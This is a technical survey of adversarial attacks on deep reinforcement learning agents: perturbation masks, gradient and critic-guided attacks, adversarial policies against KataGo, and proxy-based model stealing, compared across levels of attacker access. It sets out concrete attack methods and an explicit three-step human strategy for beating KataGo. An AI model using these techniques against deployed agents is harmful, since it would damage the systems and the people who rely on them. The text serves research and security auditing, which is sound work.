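Here C_s sets how random the policy is in state s. If the football agent passes with probability 0.8 and shoots with probability 0.2, the pass is worth C_s × log 4, or about 1.39 C_s, more than the shot. The attacker can therefore identify the worst action without a critic, which is useful when the developer has withheld it. Choosing when to attack is harder, because C_s can vary between states and the attacker does not know whether a gap of 1.39 C_s in one state is larger than a gap of 2 C_s in another. The relation also assumes an optimal policy, which real agents only approximate.

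### Perturbations prepared in advance

The gradient attack needs a new calculation for every frame. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020) object that this may be too slow for an attack in real time, and that earlier attackers could rewrite the agent's memory. Huang and colleagues altered all four stacked frames, although three were already stored inside the agent. The attacker in *CopyCAT* has read-only access to the agent. It has the weights and architecture, but it can alter only the newest frame, before the agent receives it.

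The attacker computes one perturbation, or mask, for each action. To make the mask for "move left", the attacker collects 10,000 observations by watching the victim play, then adjusts the mask by gradient steps until adding it to any of those frames makes the victim likely to move left. Every pixel of the mask must stay within ε. During the attack, a separate policy chosen by the attacker observes the game and picks an action, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the frame. This requires no further calculation on the victim's network, so the attacker needs the copy only while preparing the masks.

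The victims were DQN agents, and the attacker tried to make them follow the policy of a stronger agent trained with an algorithm called Rainbow. A successful attack would therefore raise the victim's score. Hussenot and colleagues chose a stronger policy to distinguish control from damage. Almost any disturbance can make an agent play worse, but a DQN agent that suddenly scores like a Rainbow agent must be following the attacker's chosen policy.

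The masks made the victim take the chosen action more than 99% of the time, and its score reached Rainbow's. A targeted version of the gradient sign method, limited to the newest frame, succeeded at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders, and its victims never matched Rainbow's score. Even 85% control was not enough in one test, presumably because a few badly timed mistakes can undo many correct moves. The comparison somewhat favours the masks, since Hussenot and colleagues optimised each one over thousands of frames and allowed the gradient method a single step, but it is still fair for an attacker who has to act in real time.

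In a preliminary test without the victim's weights, the researchers made the masks using four other DQN agents. They prepared 100 candidate masks for each action, tried them on the victim, and kept the ones that worked best. These masks worked in Air Raid, the only game reported for this test, but less well than masks made with the victim's own weights. The researchers expected precise control to be harder to transfer than simple disruption, because agents trained from different starting weights may divide up the same situations very differently.

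### Learning where to push

Both of the more recent white-box attacks below add a stage of preparation to the gradient step, and they spend it on different things.

Zhang and colleagues attacked two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each robot's controller reads 34 numbers that describe its body and joints and sets 12 joint angles 100 times a second. Their method, STAR, perturbs the 34 numbers, taking the direction of each change from the gradient of the copied policy. A second network learns how to distribute the perturbation across the numbers. They train this network by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the victim's reward as its reward, so it can favour changes that harm the victim's performance several steps later.

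STAR reduced Aliengo's reward by 33.9% and ANYmal's by 45.4%. It also increased ANYmal's falls from about one in 4,000 control steps to one in 134. The single-step gradient method reduced reward by 13.0% on Aliengo and 20.6% on ANYmal, and random noise of the same size reduced it by less than 1.5% on either robot. The closest competitor, a gradient attack with 20 steps and randomised inputs, reduced reward by 28.4% on Aliengo and 38.2% on ANYmal. On Aliengo, STAR's lead over this competitor is only about two standard errors over 20 episodes, so the ANYmal result is more convincing.

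The paper's theory gives less support than its experiments. Its two theorems, as printed, depend on the sum of the changes in probability across all actions. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after an attack, so the changes always sum to zero. The condition that every successful attack must meet is therefore always met, and the condition that is supposed to guarantee success is met only if the attack leaves the policy unchanged.

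*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic to attack DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of how its world changes and keeps a running memory of what it has seen. A perturbation on one frame tends to fade in that memory, which weakens attacks that treat each frame separately.

The attacker first runs the frozen victim without interference. For each of 600 frames, the attacker takes eight gradient steps to find a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate. Each perturbation has 12,288 numbers, one for each colour value in a 64 by 64 image. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of data, then extracts the 32 that account for most of the variation. During the attack, the attacker searches only for the best mixture of these 32 directions. Each mixture is averaged with the previous one, so that the perturbation changes gradually and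 keeps pushing the victim's memory the same way.

The experiments compared CIVA with five earlier attacks that had the same access and could also change each pixel by at most 24 steps on the 256-level scale. The victims were a simulated walking robot and a Pong player.

| Attack | Fall in the walker's reward | Fall in the Pong player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CIVA | 26.1% | 85.7% |
| UAP-RL, one fixed pattern | 23.3% | 14.3% |
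| DAPGD | 18.8% | 9.5% |
| PA-AD | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Illusory | 16.5% | 23.8% |
| MAD | 1.8% | 66.7% |

Each of these averages comes from five episodes. In Pong, the score fell from 21 to 3, but the lowest possible score is −21, so the victim still won more points than it lost.

Assuming that the attacker has the weights sets a high standard only if the developer also finds a good way to use them. Every attacker in the table had the weights, but a developer who tested the walker only with MAD would have concluded that it was almost immune, and one who tested the Pong player only with DAPGD would have thought it fairly robust. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy* set out to characterise the optimal attack, but its method, PA-AD, came fourth on the walker.

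It is less clear how much of CIVA's success comes from the critic. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the critic with DreamerV3's prediction of the immediate reward, the walker lost only 4.8%. This suggests that an estimate of long-run return guides an attack much better than an estimate of the next reward. But when a critic-guided attack changed all 12,288 numbers, without the 32 patterns or the averaging, the walker lost 12.6%, less than it lost to four of the five earlier attacks. The researchers did not try building the patterns from the policy's own gradients, so an attacker who had the policy but no critic might do about as well.

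### When a white-box attack fails

Dabholkar and colleagues used the gradient sign method on their StarCraft II commanders. In most cases, small perturbations sharply reduced the agent's typical reward. In one scenario, the aircraft the agent needed to win finished with 2% of their health on average. The attack barely affected one agent, which played poorly even without interference. The researchers then stopped training a second agent early, when it was about as weak as the first, and it also resisted the attack.

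To find out why, they drew 10,000 random points around one observation and found that the agent's response hardly changed. They concluded that the network's output is flat in that region, which makes the agent robust to small changes in the observation. They left the link with training quality for later work.

The experiment does not rule out a successful attack. Kos and Song found that gradient perturbations are far more effective than random noise, so 10,000 random points could easily miss a harmful direction. A network that is almost certain of its action also has a loss close to zero and a tiny gradient, and the signs of such small numbers may be a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues add a little noise to the input before computing the gradient for much the same reason. Hussenot and colleagues found an untrained DQN easier to control than a trained one. An untrained network may not strongly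 favor any action, whereas a poorly trained one may choose the same action almost everywhere. A developer who sees a gradient attack fail should try a different attack before calling the agent safe.

### An opponent that reads the victim's network

Gradients are less helpful to an attacker who can only play against the victim. The attacker's move affects the victim through the game, and the attacker usually cannot differentiate the game. Casper and colleagues use the copy as a source of information instead. At each step, they run the victim's network on the current state s and give the attacker an extended input:

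(s, m), where m = (π_victim(s), V_victim(s), ℓ(s))

The attacker receives m, which consists of the victim's probability for each action, its value estimate, and the activations of the final layer that feeds both. The attacker is otherwise an ordinary PPO agent that learns by playing. Casper and colleagues feed m into the attacker's network near the middle and again just before the output, so that it can learn both complicated and simple uses of m.

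The researchers trained 20 football agents as victims, each for 50 million steps, the first half against a scripted opponent and the second half against another trained agent. They then trained four kinds of attacker for 50 million steps. The first, a black-box control, received only the state. The second also received the victim's action probabilities and value estimate, the third received the state and the victim's activations, and the fourth received all of these.

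All three white-box attackers learned faster than the control and finished with a better goal difference. One-sided tests gave p-values of 0.00638 for the attacker that saw actions and value, 0.00001 for the one that saw activations, and 0.00002 for the one that saw everything. The two attackers that saw activations did as well after 5 million steps as the control after 50 million.

In principle, the extra input gives the attacker no new information. The victim is frozen and both players see the same state, so π, V and ℓ are fixed functions of a state the control also sees. With enough training, the control could learn whatever it needed from that state. The copy spares the attacker that learning, which the results show is a large advantage. If the victim had a memory or a private view of the game, the copy could also reveal facts that the attacker could not learn from the current state.

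The head start may have another explanation, which affects how close a proxy has to be. The activations come from a network that has already spent 50 million steps learning football, so they probably encode information that would help any attacker, such as who is about to reach the ball. If that is the main reason for the gain, the activations of a different football agent might work nearly as well as the victim's. Casper and colleagues did not make that comparison. They suggest that future attackers might use a model of the victim learned from black-box access, but they did not test one.

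### Reversing the victim's value estimate

Casper and colleagues included the value estimate because of a relation between the two players' prospects:

V_adversary(s) ≈ −V_victim(s)

It follows from adding the two returns together. If both players discount future rewards at the same rate, and both values refer to the same match-up, then:

V_adversary(s) + V_victim(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r_adversary,ₜ + r_victim,ₜ)]

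The relation is exact when one player's reward always equals the other's loss, because every term on the right is then zero. If the rewards do not quite cancel, small errors can accumulate. With γ at 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 at every step adds up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as the reward for a goal.

In the football game, a goal gives one side a reward and the other an equal penalty, but the 0.1 bonus for moving the ball forward may have no matching penalty. If each side collects the bonus for its own attacks, both can earn it in the same match. Suppose both sides expect to score the same number of goals, and the victim expects 0.3 in bonuses and the attacker 0.2. Flipping the sign of the victim's estimate gives −0.3 as the attacker's value, but the true value is 0.2.

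The condition that both values refer to the same match-up is harder to meet, because the critic learned its estimates against other opponents. Those estimates tend to become inaccurate just as an attack starts to work, as happened when KataGo was confident in games it was about to lose. If the critic predicts 0.5 in a position where the attacker has learned to win, and the victim's true value is −0.6, reversing the critic's estimate gives the attacker a value of −0.5 when its true value is 0.6.

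The two recent attacks on observations also suggest that the victim's critic is a poor guide to what the victim earns under attack. Zhang and colleagues define their attacker's reward as exactly the negative of the victim's, which fully satisfies the first condition, but they still train a new value network on what the victim earns under attack. CIVA deliberately lowers the critic's estimate below what the agent would actually earn, so anyone who relied on the critic during the attack would get a false value.

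The estimate can still be useful to an adversarial policy. Casper and colleagues supply it as an input and let the attacker train its own value network, which can learn when to use the estimate as is, rescale it or ignore it. A critic whose errors are consistent may still speed up learning.

### What developers and auditors gain

The defender's advantage depends on fixing the faults it finds. Casper and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot, which they trained alongside an adversary that disturbed its actions, a method known to make such agents more robust. An adversary that could read the robot's network produced no clear improvement over one that could not. The test used one simple environment, but it is the only direct test they report of whether white-box adversaries help fix faults.

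They also tried the approach on GPT-2, a small language model, with adversaries that altered its internal activations to make it produce toxic text. Nine adversaries could also read the activations, and nine controls could not. The adversaries with read access learned faster (p = 0.00193 after 90,000 steps), but the two groups performed about equally after 150,000. The controls could still alter the activations, so "black-box" here means only that they could not read them.

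The case for giving auditors white-box access is strongest when they can practice only a limited amount against the agent, as when a developer hosts it and caps its use. With the agent's activations, an auditor allowed 5 million steps could find what would otherwise take 50 million, but the developer would have to supply those activations at every step. An auditor who had the weights could run the agent privately, without the cap. The tenfold reduction in steps would then save computing time. If each step needed a real robot or a slow simulator, though, the extra 45 million steps could keep anyone from running the test.

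## The case for assuming only that the attacker can run the victim

An auditor or customer who can run an agent privately gets much of the value of a copy without looking inside it. Someone who buys a Go program, a robot or a car can feed it chosen inputs and record what it does, even if the maker has sealed the weights. Researchers who take the second view of access therefore assume that the attacker has a runnable copy and nothing more. An attacker with this gray-box access cannot compute exact gradients, read activations or initialize its own network from the victim's weights. It can still practise against the copy as much as its computing power allows and find out what the victim would do in positions that have not yet arisen. The attack on KataGo is the best evidence that this access is enough to beat a very strong agent.

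### The limits the KataGo attackers set themselves

Anyone can download KataGo's weights, but Wang and colleagues chose not to read them, so that their method could also be used against programs sold with their weights hidden. This made the adversary much harder to train, because it had to start from random weights, whereas a copy of KataGo's network would have started with professional-level skill at Go. But they thought an adversary starting from random weights would explore odd ways of winning, while a copy of KataGo might just become a better KataGo.

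In a side experiment they did start an adversary from the weights of an early KataGo version, and trained it against KataGo with the added rule against passing too soon. The adversary learned to create a seki, a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. The rule stopped KataGo from passing, so it had to move first. The same adversary lost to KataGo without the rule. A single run doesn't settle whether borrowed weights help, but here the adversary that started from them found a flaw in the added rule rather than in KataGo itself.

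Wang and colleagues also needed a way to tell an attack from good play, since a stronger Go program would beat KataGo too. They looked for a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. They tracked computing time as well, to rule out the trivial method of training a second KataGo for longer.

### Searching against one particular opponent

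Go has far too many continuations for a program to examine them all. Monte-Carlo tree search grows a tree of promising ones, a position at a time. It starts from the current board and walks down the tree, choosing a move at each position, until it comes to a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, the search adds it to the tree, and the next walk begins. On its own turns the program follows the move with the highest score:

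score = V + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions the search has examined so far through that move, and P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. The search has examined n positions through that move and N through all the moves combined. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has examined less often.

Suppose α is 1 and there are two moves, each with a probability of 0.5. The search has examined 12 positions after the first move, with an average value of 0.6, and 4 after the second, with an average of 0.4. The first scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 4 / 13 = 0.75 and the second scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 4 / 5 = 0.80, so the search examines the second move next even though its average value is lower. When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move it explored most.

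On the opponent's turns, ordinary search applies the same formula from the opponent's side. This assumes the opponent judges positions as the program does, so the search misses the mistakes an adversary wants to exploit. Suppose a certain win is worth 1 and a certain loss 0, and a trap wins if the opponent ignores it but loses if the opponent defends. Ordinary search finds the defence and values the trap at close to 0, as if the opponent will play it. If KataGo would defend only 5% of the time, the trap is worth 0.95.

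Wang and colleagues' search, Adversarial MCTS, uses the adversary's network on the adversary's turns and KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. Its three versions differ in how accurately they predict KataGo's move.

| Version | How it predicts KataGo's move | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Draws a move from KataGo's policy network | One run of the network |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages the policy over rotated and reflected boards, then draws a move | Up to eight runs |
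| A-MCTS-R | Runs KataGo's own search | As many runs as KataGo has visits |

The version of the attack that uses the least compute needs only one move from the copy for each position, sampled with the network's probabilities, and never uses the probabilities directly. A sealed program that returned only its chosen move would be enough, as long as the owner could switch off its search and it picked moves with the same probabilities as its network. If the owner could not switch off the search, every prediction would take as much compute as in A-MCTS-R.

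### Training an adversary that starts by losing every game

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in games against KataGo, which had itself learned by self-play. They used only the positions where it was the adversary's turn, because they wanted the adversary to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. They trained the adversary's policy network to predict the outcome of the adversary's own search, and its value network to predict who would win.

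A network with random weights loses practically every game against KataGo, so it can learn almost nothing from the results alone. The adversary was trained with KataGo's own method, in which the network also predicts details such as which player will own each point of the board at the end. These details vary even among lost games, so the adversary could learn from them before it won a game.

It also began against weaker opponents. The first adversary played six successive versions of KataGo without search, moving to the next whenever it won more than half its games. The second went through 28 stages. It played eleven versions without search, then the last of these again with 2 visits per move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. Against the searching opponents, it had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

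This series of opponents was available because KataGo's developer publishes the versions saved throughout its training. The buyer of a finished program normally gets only one version. Its easier difficulty settings might serve as substitutes, but Wang and colleagues did not test the attack without the older versions.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first adversary, called the pass-adversary, secures one corner and leaves stray stones in the areas that KataGo surrounds. Human players would agree that these stones are dead and remove them, leaving KataGo far ahead. Under the rules used here, though, KataGo generally has to capture the stones before the area counts as its own. It passes without doing so, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary winning on points.

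Some Go players suspected that KataGo passed out of politeness, as a human would in a game that was plainly won. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and that its training had included these rules. Even so, the pass-adversary exposes a mistake about when to stop, which is little evidence about KataGo's play before then. The second attack is stronger evidence because it beats KataGo by capturing its stones.

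For this attack, Wang and colleagues added the passing rule and trained a new adversary, the cyclic-adversary, from scratch. It wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones and plays with 600 visits per move.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No search | No | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
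| Cyclic | 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| Cyclic | 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and passes the best humans at about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The win rate at 10 million visits is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, because it rests on only 50 games. To finish those games in reasonable time, they split the search across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken a program slightly for a given number of visits.

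Neither adversary is good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both. The cyclic-adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server over a month and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and takes about a fiftieth as much computation to run.

The pass-adversary trained for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 days. The cyclic-adversary took 2,223 days, or 14.0%, although an earlier version that had used 7.6% won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the passing rule. Most of the compute went to running the victim, since every training game against a KataGo with a large search budget requires running that search. The cyclic-adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had.

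Training on this scale depends on the attacker having its own copy of the victim. The cyclic-adversary played about a million games. If it made 100 moves in each, and KataGo was to move in about half of the 600 positions it examined per move, training required about 30 billion predictions of KataGo's moves. A company that hosted the victim on its own servers would notice a customer making that many queries. It would hardly need a rate limit, because the bill alone would stop most attackers.

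### How much an accurate prediction is worth

A-MCTS-S predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo doesn't search, but underestimates KataGo's play when it does. That is why the pass-adversary, facing KataGo with 8 visits, won only 15% of games with A-MCTS-S, compared with 88% with A-MCTS-R. Giving the adversary more visits did not raise the 15% win rate, because the deeper search still relied on wrong predictions of KataGo's replies.

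However, exact prediction stopped helping as KataGo's visits increased. A-MCTS-R won 8% of games at 16 KataGo visits, and neither version could exploit KataGo at 32. Exact prediction tells an attacker whether an attack will work on the victim, but this doesn't help if the attack no longer works.

A-MCTS-R did not improve the cyclic-adversary's results against KataGo with up to 128 visits, where the version that takes less compute was already winning nearly every game. This is weak evidence against exact prediction, because there was almost no room for improvement. An older cyclic-adversary, which had trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits, did better with exact prediction and won all its games that way.

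Wang and colleagues found more room for improvement against stronger opponents. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the cyclic-adversary lost nine. A Go expert on the team found that in five of those losses, the adversary had reached a winning position and then let KataGo's ring escape. The researchers replayed those five positions with A-MCTS-R and varied how much of KataGo's search it simulated.

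| KataGo visits simulated | Blunders avoided, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

Simulating 100 visits fixed three of the five mistakes. It adds about 60,000 evaluations per move, which is small compared with the million KataGo itself uses. An owner who can't run the victim at its full settings may therefore still gain from running it at reduced ones. The five positions are a small sample, chosen because the adversary had gone wrong in them, but an expert's review of ten other losses found the same kind of error. In four of those games, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring or force its capture, partly because it predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend and so didn't treat the capture as urgent.

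The cyclic-adversary used its copy of KataGo both to predict moves and as a training opponent. The predictions ignored KataGo's search, but the training opponent used it. The cyclic-adversary probably succeeded because its network learned which traps work from thousands of games against a searching KataGo, so the crude predictions inside its own search mattered less. The pass-adversary had never trained against a searching opponent and had nothing to make up for its bad predictions. If this explanation is right, an attacker who can run the complete product can manage with a rough model of it, while one who can train only against a rough model may do much worse.

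### Why KataGo does not see the danger

KataGo's value network is badly wrong in games against both attacks. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against the pass-adversary, of which KataGo lost 247. After KataGo's last move in every game, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before a loss by 86.3. The adversary's own value network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6% before its final pass, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%.

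KataGo's estimate of its chances stays high for almost as long against the cyclic-adversary. In one game the expert studied, KataGo rated its chances above 90% before move 10. It could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. After that the ring was lost, and KataGo played on for another 109 moves.

Rings of this kind are rare in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the ring's liberties, the empty points next to it, several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues later read KataGo's activations to help look for the source of the error, but they had found the attack without using them.

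More search helps KataGo only if the search reaches the capture. A search averages the values of the positions it visits, and the network overestimates KataGo's chances in every position before the capture. KataGo therefore needs more search when the capture is more moves away. Wang and colleagues took ten positions that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and searched them again with 500,000. KataGo found a winning move in eight of them.

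The adversary adapted to this. In games against KataGo with modest search, the ring fell an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. In games the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

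### The strategy travels better than the program

Wang and colleagues then played the cyclic-adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Few human players could win even one game against either program, so the programs share some of KataGo's weakness. But the adversary almost always beat KataGo, and an attack that works about 5% of the time is of limited use.

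People did better with the same idea. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help, following a simple plan:

1. Build a small group and tempt the opponent to surround it with a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside, without alarming the opponent.
3. Make the capture certain before the opponent defends, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

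On a public server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

These results aren't directly comparable, because the 14 wins were against a version of KataGo and the program's 6.1% win rate was against Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues do not give the expert's win rate against Leela Zero. Still, we have good reasons to expect a person to transfer the attack more reliably. The adversary's search continued to predict KataGo's moves even when it played a different opponent, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong. When a game left the lines it had practised, it played only at a beginner's level. The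 expert understood the purpose of the trap, could play the rest of the game well, and could adjust when the opponent did something new.

The wrong predictions and the weak play both hurt the adversary, and the matches do not show which mattered more. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are both public, so a further test could have let the adversary's search run the actual opponent. If the win rate had risen sharply, the adversary would have lacked only a runnable copy of the right program. If not, it would have needed to practise against its new opponent.

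The human games are the more worrying result for a defender. Sealing or withholding a program does not protect it from a strategy that someone worked out on a different, public program and can explain in three steps. The expert needed neither his opponents' weights nor copies of the programs to run. But he needed the cyclic-adversary's games, which took a copy of KataGo and a lot of computing to produce.

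### Approximate best response

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at about the same time, in *Approximate Exploitability*, to measure how badly an agent can lose. A best response is a policy that earns the highest possible average return against a fixed opponent. The opponent's exploitability is how much more that policy earns than perfect players would earn against each other. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays both colours equally often, perfect players average 0. An adversary that wins 72% of its games averages 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, so its victim's exploitability is at least 0.44.

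Nobody can compute the best response in a game as large as Go. A learned adversary only approximates it, so, as Timbers and colleagues stress, its winnings are a lower bound on the victim's weakness. An imperfect copy of the victim is therefore safe to use for measurement, because it can't make the victim look weaker than it is. If the copy predicts the victim badly, the adversary plays worse and the measured weakness shrinks. The attack may also fail, and a developer would be wrong to take the low figure as reassurance.

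The ISMCTS-BR search also runs the opponent's policy whenever it is the opponent's turn, and in card games it uses the policy to infer what the opponent is holding. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and its policy raises 90% of the time with a strong hand and 30% with a weak one. After a raise, the chance of a strong hand is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. The attacker can't see the cards, but it can get these raise probabilities by running its copy of the policy on every hand the opponent might have, as long as there are few enough hands to list.

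They checked the method on opponents weak enough for the exact value of the best response to be available. Against a player who acts at random in two-player poker with fixed bets, the best response wins 4.4 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per hand, averaged over the two seats. ISMCTS-BR won 3.98, and an earlier method designed specifically for poker won 2.845.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90% of Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The replica was private, so outsiders could not measure its strength directly. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from a top-300 human player to slightly better than any human, well short of KataGo with millions of visits. Timbers and colleagues worked at DeepMind, which built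 AlphaZero, and could have used the weights, yet their attack's search needed only to query the policy.

They also considered attackers with less access to the opponent. If the opponent returns an action without its probabilities, the attacker can query it repeatedly and count how often it returns each action. A hundred queries would be enough to estimate a probability of 0.8 to within about 0.04. If the opponent is slow, the attacker can train a faster network to imitate it and search with that. Both methods weaken the adversary by an amount that depends on the opponent. If the opponent always plays its most likely action, repeated queries would not reveal its probabilities, but the attacker would not need them.

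### A "black-box" attack that starts from a working copy

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) calls its attack black-box because the attack uses neither the victim's weights nor its architecture. But the paper's first listed assumption is that the attacker has "a working copy or surrogate" of the victim and of its environment, which is gray-box access by the definitions used for KataGo.

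The attack alters what the victim does instead of what it sees. The victims are simulated robots that have learned to drive to a randomly placed goal. Each robot sends two control signals between −1 and 1, and the attacker adds its own numbers to them to steer the robot to a different place. The attacker is an agent trained with PPO for 5 million steps. Its reward at each step is how much closer the robot has moved to the attacker's goal. The attacker also receives +1 if the robot reaches that goal and −1 if the robot reaches its original one.

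Lee and colleagues trained two groups of attackers. Both saw the victim's control signals and knew the distance to the attacker's goal, but only one also saw the victim's observations. Each time the robot reached a goal, a new pair of goals appeared. The table gives the average number of goals the robot reached in 1,000 steps when the two goals were at least 0.5 apart.

| Robot | What the attacker saw | Attacker's goals reached | Robot's own goals reached |
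|---|---|---|---|
| Point (simple steering) | Observations and signals | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point (simple steering) | Signals only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car (two driven wheels) | Observations and signals | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car (two driven wheels) | Signals only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The attackers that saw only the signals did better than those that saw everything. Lee and colleagues suggest that the signals already contain what an attacker needs, and that the observations act as noise and slow its learning. An ideal attacker could ignore the observations, so the result reflects how hard the attackers were to train. It also rests on few runs. For the simpler robot, four of the five attackers that saw only signals learned to do well, compared with two of the five that saw everything. For the car, the counts were two and one.

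The attack's success also depended on the victim. Lee and colleagues trained 15 more car robots and found that those that often sent signals of exactly −1 or 1 were harder to divert than those that steered gently. An attacker with a copy could check for this before choosing its targets.

Unlike the KataGo adversary, this attacker needs its copy of the victim only for training. During the attack it reads the real robot's signals as they are sent, so it doesn't have to predict them. However, it needs access to the robot's control line, and a copy of the environment as well as the victim. The environment is easy to copy in Go, where the rules fit in a short program. The owner of a real car has the victim but no exact simulator of the roads. Practicing on real roads for 5 million steps at 50 a second would take more than a day of continuous driving, and the car would crash during training.

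Lee and colleagues' phrase "or surrogate" would extend the attack to people who own no copy. Their experiments don't support that extension, because every attacker trained against the same victim it later attacked.

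## The case that a proxy learned from behaviour is enough

Other researchers have tested the surrogates that Lee and colleagues allowed for but did not try. They argue that keeping an agent's weights secret does not protect it if people can watch it work. Anyone who records what the agent perceives and how it responds can train a network on those records until the network mostly makes the same choices as the agent. The attacker has white-box access to this proxy and can study it without further contact with the victim.

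Recordings show the victim behaving normally, but an attack relies on situations that are missing from them, such as an opponent who plays strangely or pixels whose shade has changed slightly. The proxy therefore has to share the victim's weaknesses that the recordings don't show. There is some reason to expect this, because Huang and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between agents that had learned the same Atari game separately.

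### Asking the victim for all its values

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), Behzadan and Munir trained a second deep Q-network and used the fast gradient sign method on it to make perturbations that fooled another agent trained in the same environment. They used these perturbations to corrupt the training of an agent learning Pong. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Pan and colleagues trained a proxy on the victim's outputs. Their attacker sends the victim an observation and gets back its Q-value for every action, which is about as much as a query could reveal.

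The proxy learns to reproduce the pattern of these values. Xiao and colleagues divide the victim's Q-values by a constant τ, called the temperature, and convert them into probabilities p with a softmax. They train the proxy's probabilities p̂ to match by minimising

loss = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a) / p̂(a))

Suppose the victim values braking at 2.0 and steering left at 1.9. A record of its actions would show only that it braked. With τ at 0.1, the values become probabilities of 73% and 27%, from which the proxy can learn that the decision was close. A small perturbation is most likely to change the victim's action where two options are nearly equal, so the attacker wants the proxy to get these cases right.

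Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on agents that played Atari games, controlled simulated robots and drove in the TORCS racing simulator. In TORCS, perturbations made using a proxy trained to imitate the victim did more damage than those made using an agent trained separately in the same environment. This was true whether or not the proxy had the victim's architecture.

An attacker could also use its queries to estimate gradients directly. This takes 14,112 queries for an 84 by 84 pixel image, two for each pixel, and the researchers' version designed to use fewer queries still needed between about 1,200 and 6,000. They consider both methods too slow to use while the victim is running. With a proxy, the attacker makes all its queries beforehand and then needs only one gradient calculation per frame.

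A company that hosts an agent can weaken the attack by adding noise to the values or returning only the chosen action. Developers of image classifiers have used both measures. But an agent that acts in public cannot hide its actions, and *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) points out that neither measure stops an attacker who needs only ordinary observations and the actions that follow.

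### Learning from a record of observations and actions

The attacker in Behzadan and Hsu (2019), *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, watches the victim's observations, actions and rewards without interfering, and has a copy of the environment. The task is CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The victims have learned it with DQN, PPO or A2C (a close variant of A3C).

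Behzadan and Hsu built their replicas with Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, a method designed to give a new agent a head start from an expert's records. One part of its training loss compares the action on record with the alternatives:

J = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_victim)

The margin m is 0 for the victim's action and 0.8 for any other. If the victim pushed left, and the replica values left at 1.0 and right at 0.9, the loss is (0.9 + 0.8) − 1.0 = 0.7. The loss reaches zero only when the value of left exceeds that of right by at least 0.8. Other parts of the loss tie the Q-values to the recorded rewards, so the replica learns the value of the victim's situation as well as the victim's behaviour. The replica then keeps learning by acting in the copied environment.

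In Behzadan and Hsu's first attack, a separate agent learned when to interfere with the victim. They assumed that each interference would succeed and make the victim take the action the replica rated worst. The attack reduced the victim's return by 478 to 491 points on average, even with a replica built from only 1,000 observations.

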